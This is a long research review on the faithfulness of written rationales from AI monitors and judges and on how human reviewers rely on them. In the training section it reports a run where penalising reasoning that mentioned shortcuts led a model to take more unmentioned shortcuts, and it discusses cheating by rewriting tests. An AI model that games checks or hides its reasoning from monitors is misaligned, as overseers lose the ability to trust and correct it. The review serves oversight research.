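In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that cue tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A language model performs a great many operations, and a short text has to leave most of them out. An explanation might therefore omit the cue and still correctly describe the part of the process it covers.

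They first reproduced the usual result. They gave three small models three kinds of hints, and in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those same chains of thought. When they replaced an entire chain with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one, so those chains had contributed to the answer. They also trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

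Their most useful test separates two routes by which a cue can work. In the phone example, the remark might change the monitor's verdict directly, or it might lead the monitor to write different reasoning, which then changes the verdict. Let *p*(case, reasoning) be the probability of a block, given a version of the case and a piece of reasoning. If *r*₀ is the reasoning written without the cue and *r*₁ the reasoning written with it, then

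- direct effect = *p*(with cue, *r*₀) − *p*(without cue, *r*₀);
- indirect effect = *p*(without cue, *r*₁) − *p*(without cue, *r*₀).

In an invented example, the monitor blocks the original command 10% of the time. Adding the remark but keeping the old reasoning raises that rate to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Supplying the new reasoning without the remark raises it from 10% to 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points. Most of the remark's influence then passes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions a phone.

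Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" in all three small models and on all three question sets. When a tag in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

These findings show that an explanation that omits the cue is not necessarily an afterthought. They help a reviewer less, because she still does not know about the phone, whether the rationale omitted it because it was incomplete or because it was unfaithful. An indirect effect also does not make the text a good account of the verdict. In the example, the remark led the monitor to write a worse argument, which led to the block. The text helped produce the verdict but does not reveal why the monitor wrote it. An indirect effect does help the reviewer in one respect, because if she shows that the argument is wrong, she has refuted something that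 contributed to the verdict.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model for many explanations of the same answer. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that its single explanations had been incomplete. This is weaker evidence, because a reviewer normally receives one rationale, and if every explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be about 90%. They reply that if mentions were random, the chance of at least one would grow similarly with more attempts for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models it barely grew for the other two kinds. But it would also barely grow for a hint that models mention very rarely.

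Their automatic check for mentions was poor, too. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings did not change.

### Reasons fitted to a verdict

A monitor can also report an error that does not exist, which incompleteness cannot explain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 237 solutions that three AI models had written to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models separately checked the solutions, and the lead author combined their labels to record whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one. Monitors then read the numbered steps and reported whether each solution contained an error and, if so, at which step.

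The main experiment kept the solutions the same and changed only one line of the prompt, the answer described as known to be correct. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers replaced the true answer with a wrong one from another model's attempt. The share of solutions flagged rose by an average of 58 percentage points across seven monitors. In 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%), the monitor placed the error at a step in the working instead of at the conclusion, the only part that openly disagreed with the supplied answer.

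A reviewer who received such a flag might search for a mistake in step 7, where the physics is correct. A false line in the monitor's prompt caused the verdict, and she might never see that prompt.

The same manipulation also suppressed correct flags. Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors 82 solutions that contained an error and reached a wrong final answer, and told them that this answer was correct. The flag rate was 66 percentage points lower than when monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had found the exact false step. Monitors let 98 of these through when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one. Stronger monitors were no less susceptible. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one.

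This behaviour is partly reasonable. If an answer is known to be wrong, there must be an error somewhere, and a step in the working is a fair guess. The monitors also had to report a step number and had no way to report that the conclusion contradicted the answer they were given, so the experiment does not show that they would leave this out of a written rationale. Still, the flags marked specific steps as wrong when those steps were correct.

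An agent monitor could make the same kind of mistake if its settings were out of date. Suppose a company's own server is missing from the list of trusted destinations. The monitor might flag an upload to that server but cite a harmless option in the command as suspicious. The user would then argue about the option, even though the upload was flagged because the server wasn't on the list.

Giving monitors the correct answer can also make them look better at checking reasoning than they are. Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. It rose from 0.637 without the correct answer to 0.796 with it. But a rule that ignored the working and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would have scored 0.888. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, supplying the answer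 brought no clear improvement.

Even without any answer to mislead them, the monitors often correctly flagged a flawed solution but named the wrong step. They missed 38% of the flawed solutions, named the correct step in 26% and named a wrong step in 36%. So when they flagged a flawed solution, they named the correct step only about 42% of the time. Finding the first false step is also hard for people. The physicists' labels and the AI models' labels named the same step in only 51% of the cases where both named one. But on the 19 solutions where both sets of labels and the final record agreed, the monitors still found the step only 38% of the time. So a reviewer who finds nothing wrong at the named step has not shown that the solution is sound.

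#### Written reasons that follow a label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested explanations in ordinary prose. Their subjects were judges, which are language models that compare or grade other models' work. Each judge read a document and two summaries, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its choice. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied only the labels attached to them:

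- no labels;
- labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older type of program;
- the same labels, swapped;
- credible-looking badges that carried no information;
- swapped labels, which the researchers then corrected before the judge gave a second verdict.

If a judge relies only on the text, the labels should not affect the chance of any verdict once the text is fixed: Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*), where *X* is the text, *C* the labels and *r* the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues call this cue invariance, and they also apply it to measurable features of the explanation. A judge could meet the condition for verdicts but fail it for explanations, by reaching the same verdict each time but writing reasons that suit the label. To isolate this failure, the researchers compared explanations only where the verdict had stayed the same.

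The explanations changed a great deal, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two good explanations of one verdict can use quite different words, so this alone does not show that the judges fitted their reasons to the labels. The direction of the change is more informative. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's leaned towards the wording associated with the label, compared with at most about 10% for each of the other three judges. The uninformative badges had a similar effect on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some explanations would lean towards a label's wording by chance, so it is hard to know how much the labels added without the matching figure for unlabelled summaries.

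After the researchers corrected the swapped labels, judges that used no special procedure changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Simply following the labels doesn't fully explain this, because the same judges had barely moved towards the swapped labels in the first place. Being asked a second time may have prompted some of the revisions. Yeadon and colleagues controlled for this in their own study by also asking monitors to reconsider with no new information.

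The clearest sign that judges fit their reasons to their verdicts comes from two changes of style. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its facts. Padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30–55% of the explanations contained language that matched the cue, such as praise for the summary's detail. When the judges first assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, these figures rose to 9–14% and 48–70%. The criteria may have given the judges acceptable reasons to cite for a preference that the padding had caused. A monitor that works through a list of rules could have the same weakness.

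Another procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and could not edit them. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and derived its verdict from the scores. Padding changed at most 2% of verdicts, and only 15% to 26% of explanations matched the cue. Part of the improvement came from ties, which these judges declared in 82% to 94% of unlabelled comparisons and ordinary judges almost never declared. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a monitor has to allow a command, block it or pass it to a person. The experiment also used only five small models on one task, and Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error.

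If a monitor outputs its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict, although it may still describe the causes correctly. Likewise, if someone asked a model to explain one of Claude Code's severity ratings, which come without explanations, the model would be writing its explanation after the rating had been made.

### How training can separate reasoning from behaviour

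Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model cheats at a programming task by rewriting the tests, and its chain of thought mentions the plan. If the grader penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by cheating without writing about it. Neither is penalised, so training can reinforce either.

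*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google adds that the run was small and was not part of any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

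Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. If that second figure reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, although it was taking more shortcuts.

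Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Each condition had only one small run, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for other models. But the direction of the change fits a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, which Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite, in which training against a monitor also led models to obscure their reasoning.

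Developers could unintentionally put the same pressure on a monitor. They might penalise rationales that mention the user's tone, because their policy does not allow tone to count. The monitor might then stop reacting to tone, or it might only stop mentioning it. Developers might also reward rationales that reviewers find convincing, even if they are unfaithful. The model in Google's run was solving tasks, not monitoring, so for monitors this is a risk that has not yet been demonstrated. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is harder to keep for rationales, because users read them and developers will want them to be clear and polite.

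### What carries over to monitors of agents

None of these experiments tested the written reasons of a monitor that blocks an agent's commands. The monitors that Yeadon and colleagues studied returned step numbers instead of written reasons. Tapwal and colleagues did study written reasons, but from small models that compared summaries. In the other tests, the explanations came from models that were answering questions or doing tasks.

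In these results, many kinds of models, on many tasks, omitted things that had changed their answers. A rationale that does not mention the user's tone is therefore weak evidence that tone did not affect the verdict. The user can still check the claims a rationale does make, however the monitor came to write them.

The experiments do not show what share of a monitor's rationales are unfaithful. A disclosure rate covers only the cases in which the cue changed the verdict, and researchers choose cues that change many verdicts. A monitor with a strict policy might react to irrelevant remarks far less often than the models in these tests, and fewer such remarks may reach it. A stray comment on a web page will usually not reach auto mode's monitor, though it could reach the one in Codex's Auto-review. Anything in the user's messages will reach both monitors.

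Irrelevant cues could cause a large share of false flags even if they rarely change a verdict, because false flags are rare too. If such cues caused the monitor to flag just 0.2% of acceptable actions, they would account for half of the false flags at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. A tester who removed the cues from 1,000 randomly chosen acceptable actions would expect about two verdicts to change, which is far too few to estimate how often the rationales mention the cue. Testing known false flags would be more efficient, because removing the cues should reverse about half of those verdicts.

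The same method could test Anthropic's finding that most of the misses it examined happened because the monitor treated a loose remark as permission. If Anthropic learned this from the monitor's reasoning, the remark appeared there but may not have determined the verdict. Anthropic could check by deleting the remark and running the monitor again on the same command.

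## Why refuting a stated reason may not settle the case

A stated reason can be a real cause of the verdict and still mislead the person who acts on it. In Arunkumar V's public housing example, a family was denied on two grounds, that its assets exceeded the $100,000 limit and that it owned a home. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, read the rules and the application, then wrote an explanation that cited the right regulation but gave only the first ground. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be denied again.

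A reviewer who shows that the stated reason is wrong may make the same mistake as this family and assume that nothing else supports the verdict.

### When changing the cited facts can change the decision

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something about their case. Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the denial into an approval while the request stays the same. Without that last condition, telling a student who wants a particular grant that other kinds of aid have looser rules would count as recourse, even though it wouldn't help the student get that grant.

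In symbols, let *x* be the case, *D* the decision rule and Δ the set of cited facts that the person could change without changing her request. The explanation is recourse-valid if

there is a case *y*, identical to *x* except possibly in Δ, for which *D*(*y*) = allow.

Whether such a case exists depends on the grounds for the denial. Count only minimal grounds, which contain no unnecessary facts, and leave out any facts that merely define the request. Call the resulting sets *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ. The explanation is then recourse-valid exactly when

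Δ ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

In words, the cited facts must include at least one fact from every ground. (If the request alone guarantees a denial, no explanation can give recourse, and the condition does not apply.)

In the housing case, the two grounds for denial are the family's assets and the home it owns. If the explanation cites only the assets, nothing the family does with its money will help, because owning the home is enough for a denial. An explanation that omits a ground therefore cannot give recourse.

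If the explanation cites both the assets and the home, some change to those two facts must reverse the decision. Otherwise, the rest of the application would be enough for a denial by itself, which means it would contain another ground, and the assets and the home are the only two. The same argument holds for any number of grounds, provided the explanation cites them all.

The condition guarantees only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. For example, a family that sells its home and reduces its assets to $120,000 has changed both cited facts but is still over the limit.

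Refuting one fact is enough to settle the case if every ground for the verdict depends on it. For example, if each rule against deleting a branch applied only to branches still in use, showing that nobody used the branch would remove all the grounds.

### How often one correct reason is enough

Arunkumar V converted seven existing sets of rules into programs small enough to check every possible combination of facts. Four of them control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for US government benefits. The last column of the table gives the share of denials with several grounds in which addressing only one correct reason would never reverse the denial.

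| Rule system | Denials with two or more grounds | No single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% |
| Code repositories (Cedar) | 16 of 336 | 0% |
| Approved software sources (Gatekeeper) | 192 of 448 | 100% |
| Software with special privileges (Gatekeeper) | 56 of 276 | 100% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% |
| Student aid (Title IV) | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% |
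| Public housing (HUD) | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% |

The code repository rules are the exception because all their grounds involve the same fact about the person's role. The counts weight every combination of facts equally, so they do not show how many real applicants face several grounds.

For each system, Arunkumar V then drew 30 denials with several grounds and 30 with one, making 420 cases. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations of these denials under various prompts. The larger models explained only the denials with several grounds. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program computed whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The results matched Arunkumar V's hand labels for 95% of a sample of 200 explanations.

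When a denial had one ground, checking whether the explanation cited a true reason predicted well whether it gave the applicant a way to reverse the decision. The AUROC was 0.93 for the smaller open models, where 0.5 is chance. When a denial had several grounds, the AUROC was 0.49, both for those models and for all 20 together. Of the explanations of these denials that stated at least one ground in full, 37% still gave the applicant no way to reverse the decision.

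Arunkumar V also gave three language models the case and the rules and asked them to judge a sample of the explanations. The models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their stated reasons, but these ratings were barely better than chance at identifying recourse-valid explanations (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the models were asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Asking whether changing the cited facts would change the outcome may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than asking only whether the reason is true.

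Stronger models wrote more useful explanations. On denials with several grounds, recourse validity under the default prompt was 23–70% for the smallest models and 92–99% for the five frontier models. When Arunkumar V let four open models reason longer before answering, their scores rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. But with four or more grounds, even the frontier models averaged only 84%, and the smallest models averaged 12%.

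Long lists of reasons can also conflict with official advice on clarity. US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and official guidance suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar V notes that a lender can follow that guidance and still leave an applicant without recourse if more than four reasons apply.

Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because it counts any change that would work, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to tell applicants exactly what to change, then had a program make those changes. The changes worked only 17% to 21% of the time, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid.

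Readers may not look beyond the reason they receive. In a further test, six language models acted as applicants and chose which facts to change. When the explanation named one correct reason, 73% of their answers changed only facts from that reason, and at most 4% of any model's answers addressed every reason. When the explanation named every reason, the share of answers that addressed them all ranged from 11% to 96% across the models. Because the readers were language models, the test shows only that the mistake is easy to make.

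### From fixed rules to a monitor's judgment

All of these decisions followed exact rules, so a program could list every ground for them. A language model monitor has no such list. Its written policy leaves room for judgment, and it may give different verdicts on the same command.

The condition should also apply when a reviewer disproves a stated fact, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test. An applicant changes a fact that was true, while a reviewer finds that a stated fact was false from the start, but neither affects a ground that does not include that fact. So disproving a fact can show that the verdict is wrong only if every ground includes that fact.

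Suppose the monitor blocks the deletion of remote branches because "the user probably meant only local branches". The user did mean the remote ones, so she can refute this immediately. But the agent's pattern also matches a branch that a colleague is working on, which is enough by itself to justify the block. If she overturns the verdict because the stated reason was wrong, her colleague loses the work. Claude Code's monitor could not have cited the colleague's branch, because it is not normally given the list of branches, so its verdict was right partly by luck.

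A reviewer of a language-model monitor also has to separate whether the monitor would still block the action without the stated reason from whether the action should be blocked. When a decision follows fixed rules, the rules determine both answers. In this example, the monitor might stop blocking the deletion once she explained what she meant, even though the deletion would still be harmful. A monitor can also keep blocking a harmless command because of an irrelevant detail that its rationale didn't mention.

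Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested the first of these questions on language models' own verdicts. They wrote 100 prompts that each combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to extract private data. Eight models scored each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had influenced the score most. The researchers then deleted passages and had the models score the prompts again, three times for each change. They calculated two measures for each factor:

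- necessity = the share of runs in which deleting that factor's passage changed the score;
- sufficiency = the share of runs in which the score stayed the same after they deleted all the other risky passages.

If two factors could each produce the same score alone, each would have a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because the other would still produce the score if one were deleted. Arunkumar V makes the same point about denials with several separate grounds, where no single reason is necessary.

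The factor that the models ranked third had an average necessity of only 0.22, so showing that it was absent would usually leave the score unchanged. The models left out a factor with higher necessity than the weakest one they named in 25.8% of responses, and one with higher sufficiency in 8.9%. They cited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards more often than any other risk, although directly harmful requests had more influence by both measures.

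These results do not show how often a flag would remain after its stated reason was refuted. Pawar and colleagues counted any change in the score, including a fall from 5 to 4, even though many monitors would flag both scores. With three runs per factor, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

The test by Arunkumar V that most resembles an agent monitor used eight invented rules for blocking an agent's actions. Of 67,876 possible blocked cases, 24,308 had more than one ground for the block. In these, refuting one correctly stated ground still left the action blocked 70% of the time, less often than in most of the other systems because more of the grounds shared facts. The five open models in the main comparison most often named the rule against writing to unknown domains, although it was never the first rule to apply in the sampled cases. They may have named the most striking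 ground rather than the one that decided the case, in which case refuting it would leave the deciding ground in place.

### Right and wrong flags with good and bad rationales

A verdict can be right or wrong whether or not its stated reason is convincing, so there are four possible cases. The table shows them for an engineer who reviews blocked deletions. She can see the user's request and the list of branches, but cannot ask the user what the request meant. A rationale is "refutable" if she can show that it is false or that an exception defeats it, and "sound" if it passes her check.

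| | Sound rationale | Refutable rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag | "The pattern matches a colleague's current branch." It does. | "The pattern matches the live product's branch." It doesn't, but it matches a colleague's current branch. |
| Wrong flag | "The request does not mention remote branches." True, but the user meant them and nobody needs them. | "The pattern matches the live product's branch." It doesn't, and nobody needs the branches it does match. |

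The two refutable rationales are identical, so the engineer can disprove both in the same way. Only the rest of the evidence shows which flag was right.

#### Right flags with refutable rationales

There is good evidence from software security that models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability and, if so, what caused it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as "good practice". A developer who believed the report would probably fix the wrong line, while one who showed that the blamed line was harmless might dismiss the report and also leave the bug in place.

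The ten models gave incorrect reasoning for 725 of their 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). Many of these verdicts were probably right by luck. The models were right in only about 52% of their 4,560 answers, and guessing would be right 50% of the time because half of the samples were vulnerable and half were repaired versions. A more accurate monitor might give wrong reasons for fewer of its correct verdicts.

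Newer models still give inaccurate explanations for many of their correct flags. The share was between 26% and 55% for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 in Sun and Meng's *DREA* (2026). Sun and Meng counted an explanation as inaccurate if it identified a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one. Some of those other vulnerabilities may have been real, in which case the code had two grounds for a flag and a reviewer could not have refuted the one in the explanation.

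The problem also appears when models apply written rules. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects a claim because it missed a deadline. The claimant had a valid waiver of the deadline, but the rejection was still correct because the policy did not cover the claim. A reviewer who found the waiver might wrongly approve the claim.

Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete justifications. A reviewer could refute fewer than that, because Zhao and colleagues counted a justification as complete only if it gave every ground and condition the task called for. A justification that stopped after one sufficient ground could count as incomplete even if all of it was true. AI evaluators also had trouble spotting incomplete justifications. When the decision was correct, the best of 18 evaluators had an AUROC of only 0.57 at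 telling them from complete ones.

The quality of explanations may vary a great deal between models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted errors in answers, then asked seven models to choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. On a set of difficult cases, the explanations identified the relevant difference in 44% of one model's correct choices and 92% of another's. These estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the lower one runs from 11% to 78%), and some of the failed explanations may have been vague rather than false.

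#### Wrong flags with sound rationales

A wrong verdict can also have a rationale that fits it well. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve language models with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. It found that the models could write rationales that consistently supported their verdicts even when people disagreed. Asking for a rationale did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to human preferences.

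The study treated people's preferences as the correct answers, and its consistency measure did not test whether the rationales were true. A reviewer might have refuted some rationales by checking their claims. But a reviewer who checked only whether each rationale fitted its verdict would have let many of the disputed verdicts stand.

### What a failed rationale is worth as evidence

The effect on review depends on how often rationales fail for right flags and for wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a monitor produces 100 flags, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a reviewer can refute the rationale for 6 of the right flags and 20 of the wrong ones.

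| | Rationale fails | Rationale survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the reviewer overturns a flag whenever its rationale fails, she corrects 20 errors, leaves 20 uncorrected and releases 6 dangerous actions. Her correct overturn rate, *c*, is 20/40 = 0.5, and her wrongful overturn rate, *w*, is 6/60 = 0.1. Total errors fall from 40 to 26.

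Before the reviewer reads a rationale, the chance that a flag is wrong is 40%. If the rationale fails her check, the chance rises to 20 in 26, or 77%. If it passes, the chance falls to 20 in 74, or 27%. A bad rationale is therefore evidence that the verdict is wrong, but not proof. Half of the wrong flags in this example have good rationales, so a good rationale doesn't prove the verdict right either.

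The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of *c* to *w*. Under her rule,

odds that a flag is wrong after its rationale fails = odds beforehand × *c*/*w*.

In this example, a failed rationale multiplies the odds that a flag is wrong by five. If 90% of the monitor's flags were right, this would raise the chance of a wrong flag from 10% to 36%, so most flags with failed rationales would still be right.

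A refuted rationale is also weaker evidence against a flag if the monitor often gives refutable rationales for right flags. If it did so 30% of the time, close to the rate Lu and colleagues found for correct verdicts about code, 18 of the 60 right flags would have refutable rationales. The reviewer would then release 18 dangerous actions while correcting 20 errors. At 50%, rationales would be refutable equally often for right and wrong flags, so refuting one would give her no evidence about whether the flag was right.

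Even with the original numbers, the 6 dangerous actions she releases could do more harm than the 20 false flags she corrects would have done. When a stated reason proves wrong, she would do better to check whether the deletion itself is safe. In the branch example, she would compare the pattern with the list of branches and find her colleague's branch among the matches.

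## How a machine's verdict and reasons change the reviewer's judgment

An engineer can compare a deletion pattern with a list of branches in a few minutes, and she would probably do so if she were the first to look at the command. But by the time she sees it, a monitor has blocked it and given a reason. Both the verdict and the reason can affect how much she checks, what she looks for and how she interprets what she finds.

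### Checking less, and looking for agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the case. People with this bias assume the machine is right. They also pay too little attention to information that contradicts it, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues explain in *Confirmation Bias* (2026).

In one of the founding experiments, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. These students missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when the gauges contradicted them. Students without the aid did better at the task. A reviewer who upholds a false flag makes the same kind of mistake as the students who followed a wrong recommendation, since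 the evidence against the flag may be on her screen.

People seem to become less watchful when a machine performs steadily. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked after the engines. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They had little trouble noticing failures when watching the system was their only task, but a later review that Recchia and colleagues cite found automation bias in people with a single task too.

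Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, *s* the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, *L* the loss that a correction prevents and *k* the cost of the check. On average, checking pays only if

*e* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose checking a flag takes two minutes, exposes four in five false flags and saves 20 minutes each time it exposes one. If 32% of flags are false, as in the earlier example with 100 dangerous actions, a check saves about five minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If only 5% are false, it saves 48 seconds on average, so a reviewer would save time by skipping it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee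 them.

A reviewer who does check may still stay too close to the machine's answer, an effect known as anchoring. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI system had.

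When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

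The harsh mark is the closer parallel to a false flag, because both are too severe. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, but it appeared even though the teachers had everything they needed to find the right answer. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment shows the added effect of the AI label but not how much the suggestion itself influenced their marks. The cause is also uncertain, because Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, yet report that teachers rated the supposed human grader as more able in both scenarios. None of the teachers saw a written reason for the suggested mark.

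People can also become more confident in a wrong answer after searching for evidence. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

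The model was right 75% of the time. After doing their research, participants were right 73% of the time with the guiding questions and 74% without, so they were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of the model's answers. The research made them more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong, although their confidence rose less than when the answers were right. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and had taken this as support.

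Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The material was also hard. Experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions would help a non-expert find the model's mistakes. Since every participant saw the model's answer before doing the research, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it.

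Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a language model answered questions better than people or the model alone. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which would weaken the study as evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk with the model at all. Conversations that ended in a wrong answer were also longer on average (5.6 messages from the participant, against 4.5), though harder questions may have prompted longer conversations.

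A person using that strategy can outscore the model without judging its arguments. If she knows 20% of the answers and the model is right about 70% of the rest, she will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. Her advantage disappears once the model also gets that 20% right. The user in the branch example may never lose her advantage, because she knows which branches she meant and the monitor has to infer them. A reviewer from outside the project lacks that knowledge.

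### What a written reason adds to a verdict

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of written reasons separately from the effect of the verdict. In the field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written rationales. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its recommendations to reject, and both groups with AI outperformed those working alone.

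Evaluators followed the recommendations more often when given rationales, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. They agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and when its comments on different criteria fitted together. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators took coherence as a sign that the recommendation was right. But a language model can also write a coherent case for a wrong verdict.

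Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI, but in neither did adding rationales improve on bare recommendations.

The newer version also found that rationales led evaluators to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. The rationales therefore lowered the correct overturn rate, *c*, for wrong rejections, the verdicts most like a monitor's false flags. The right answers were an expert panel's opinions of the innovations, which are less certain than a fact such as whether a branch is still in use.

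On this evidence, the many Claude Code users who see only "Blocked by classifier" may lose less than expected from not seeing the reasons. But unlike the evaluators, who could read the whole proposal, these users may have to search the conversation for the blocked command.

#### More confidence without more accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AI's verdict and then the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people were given visual puzzles in which a panel was missing from a pattern. Each person chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their choice after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, then fell to 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61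 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

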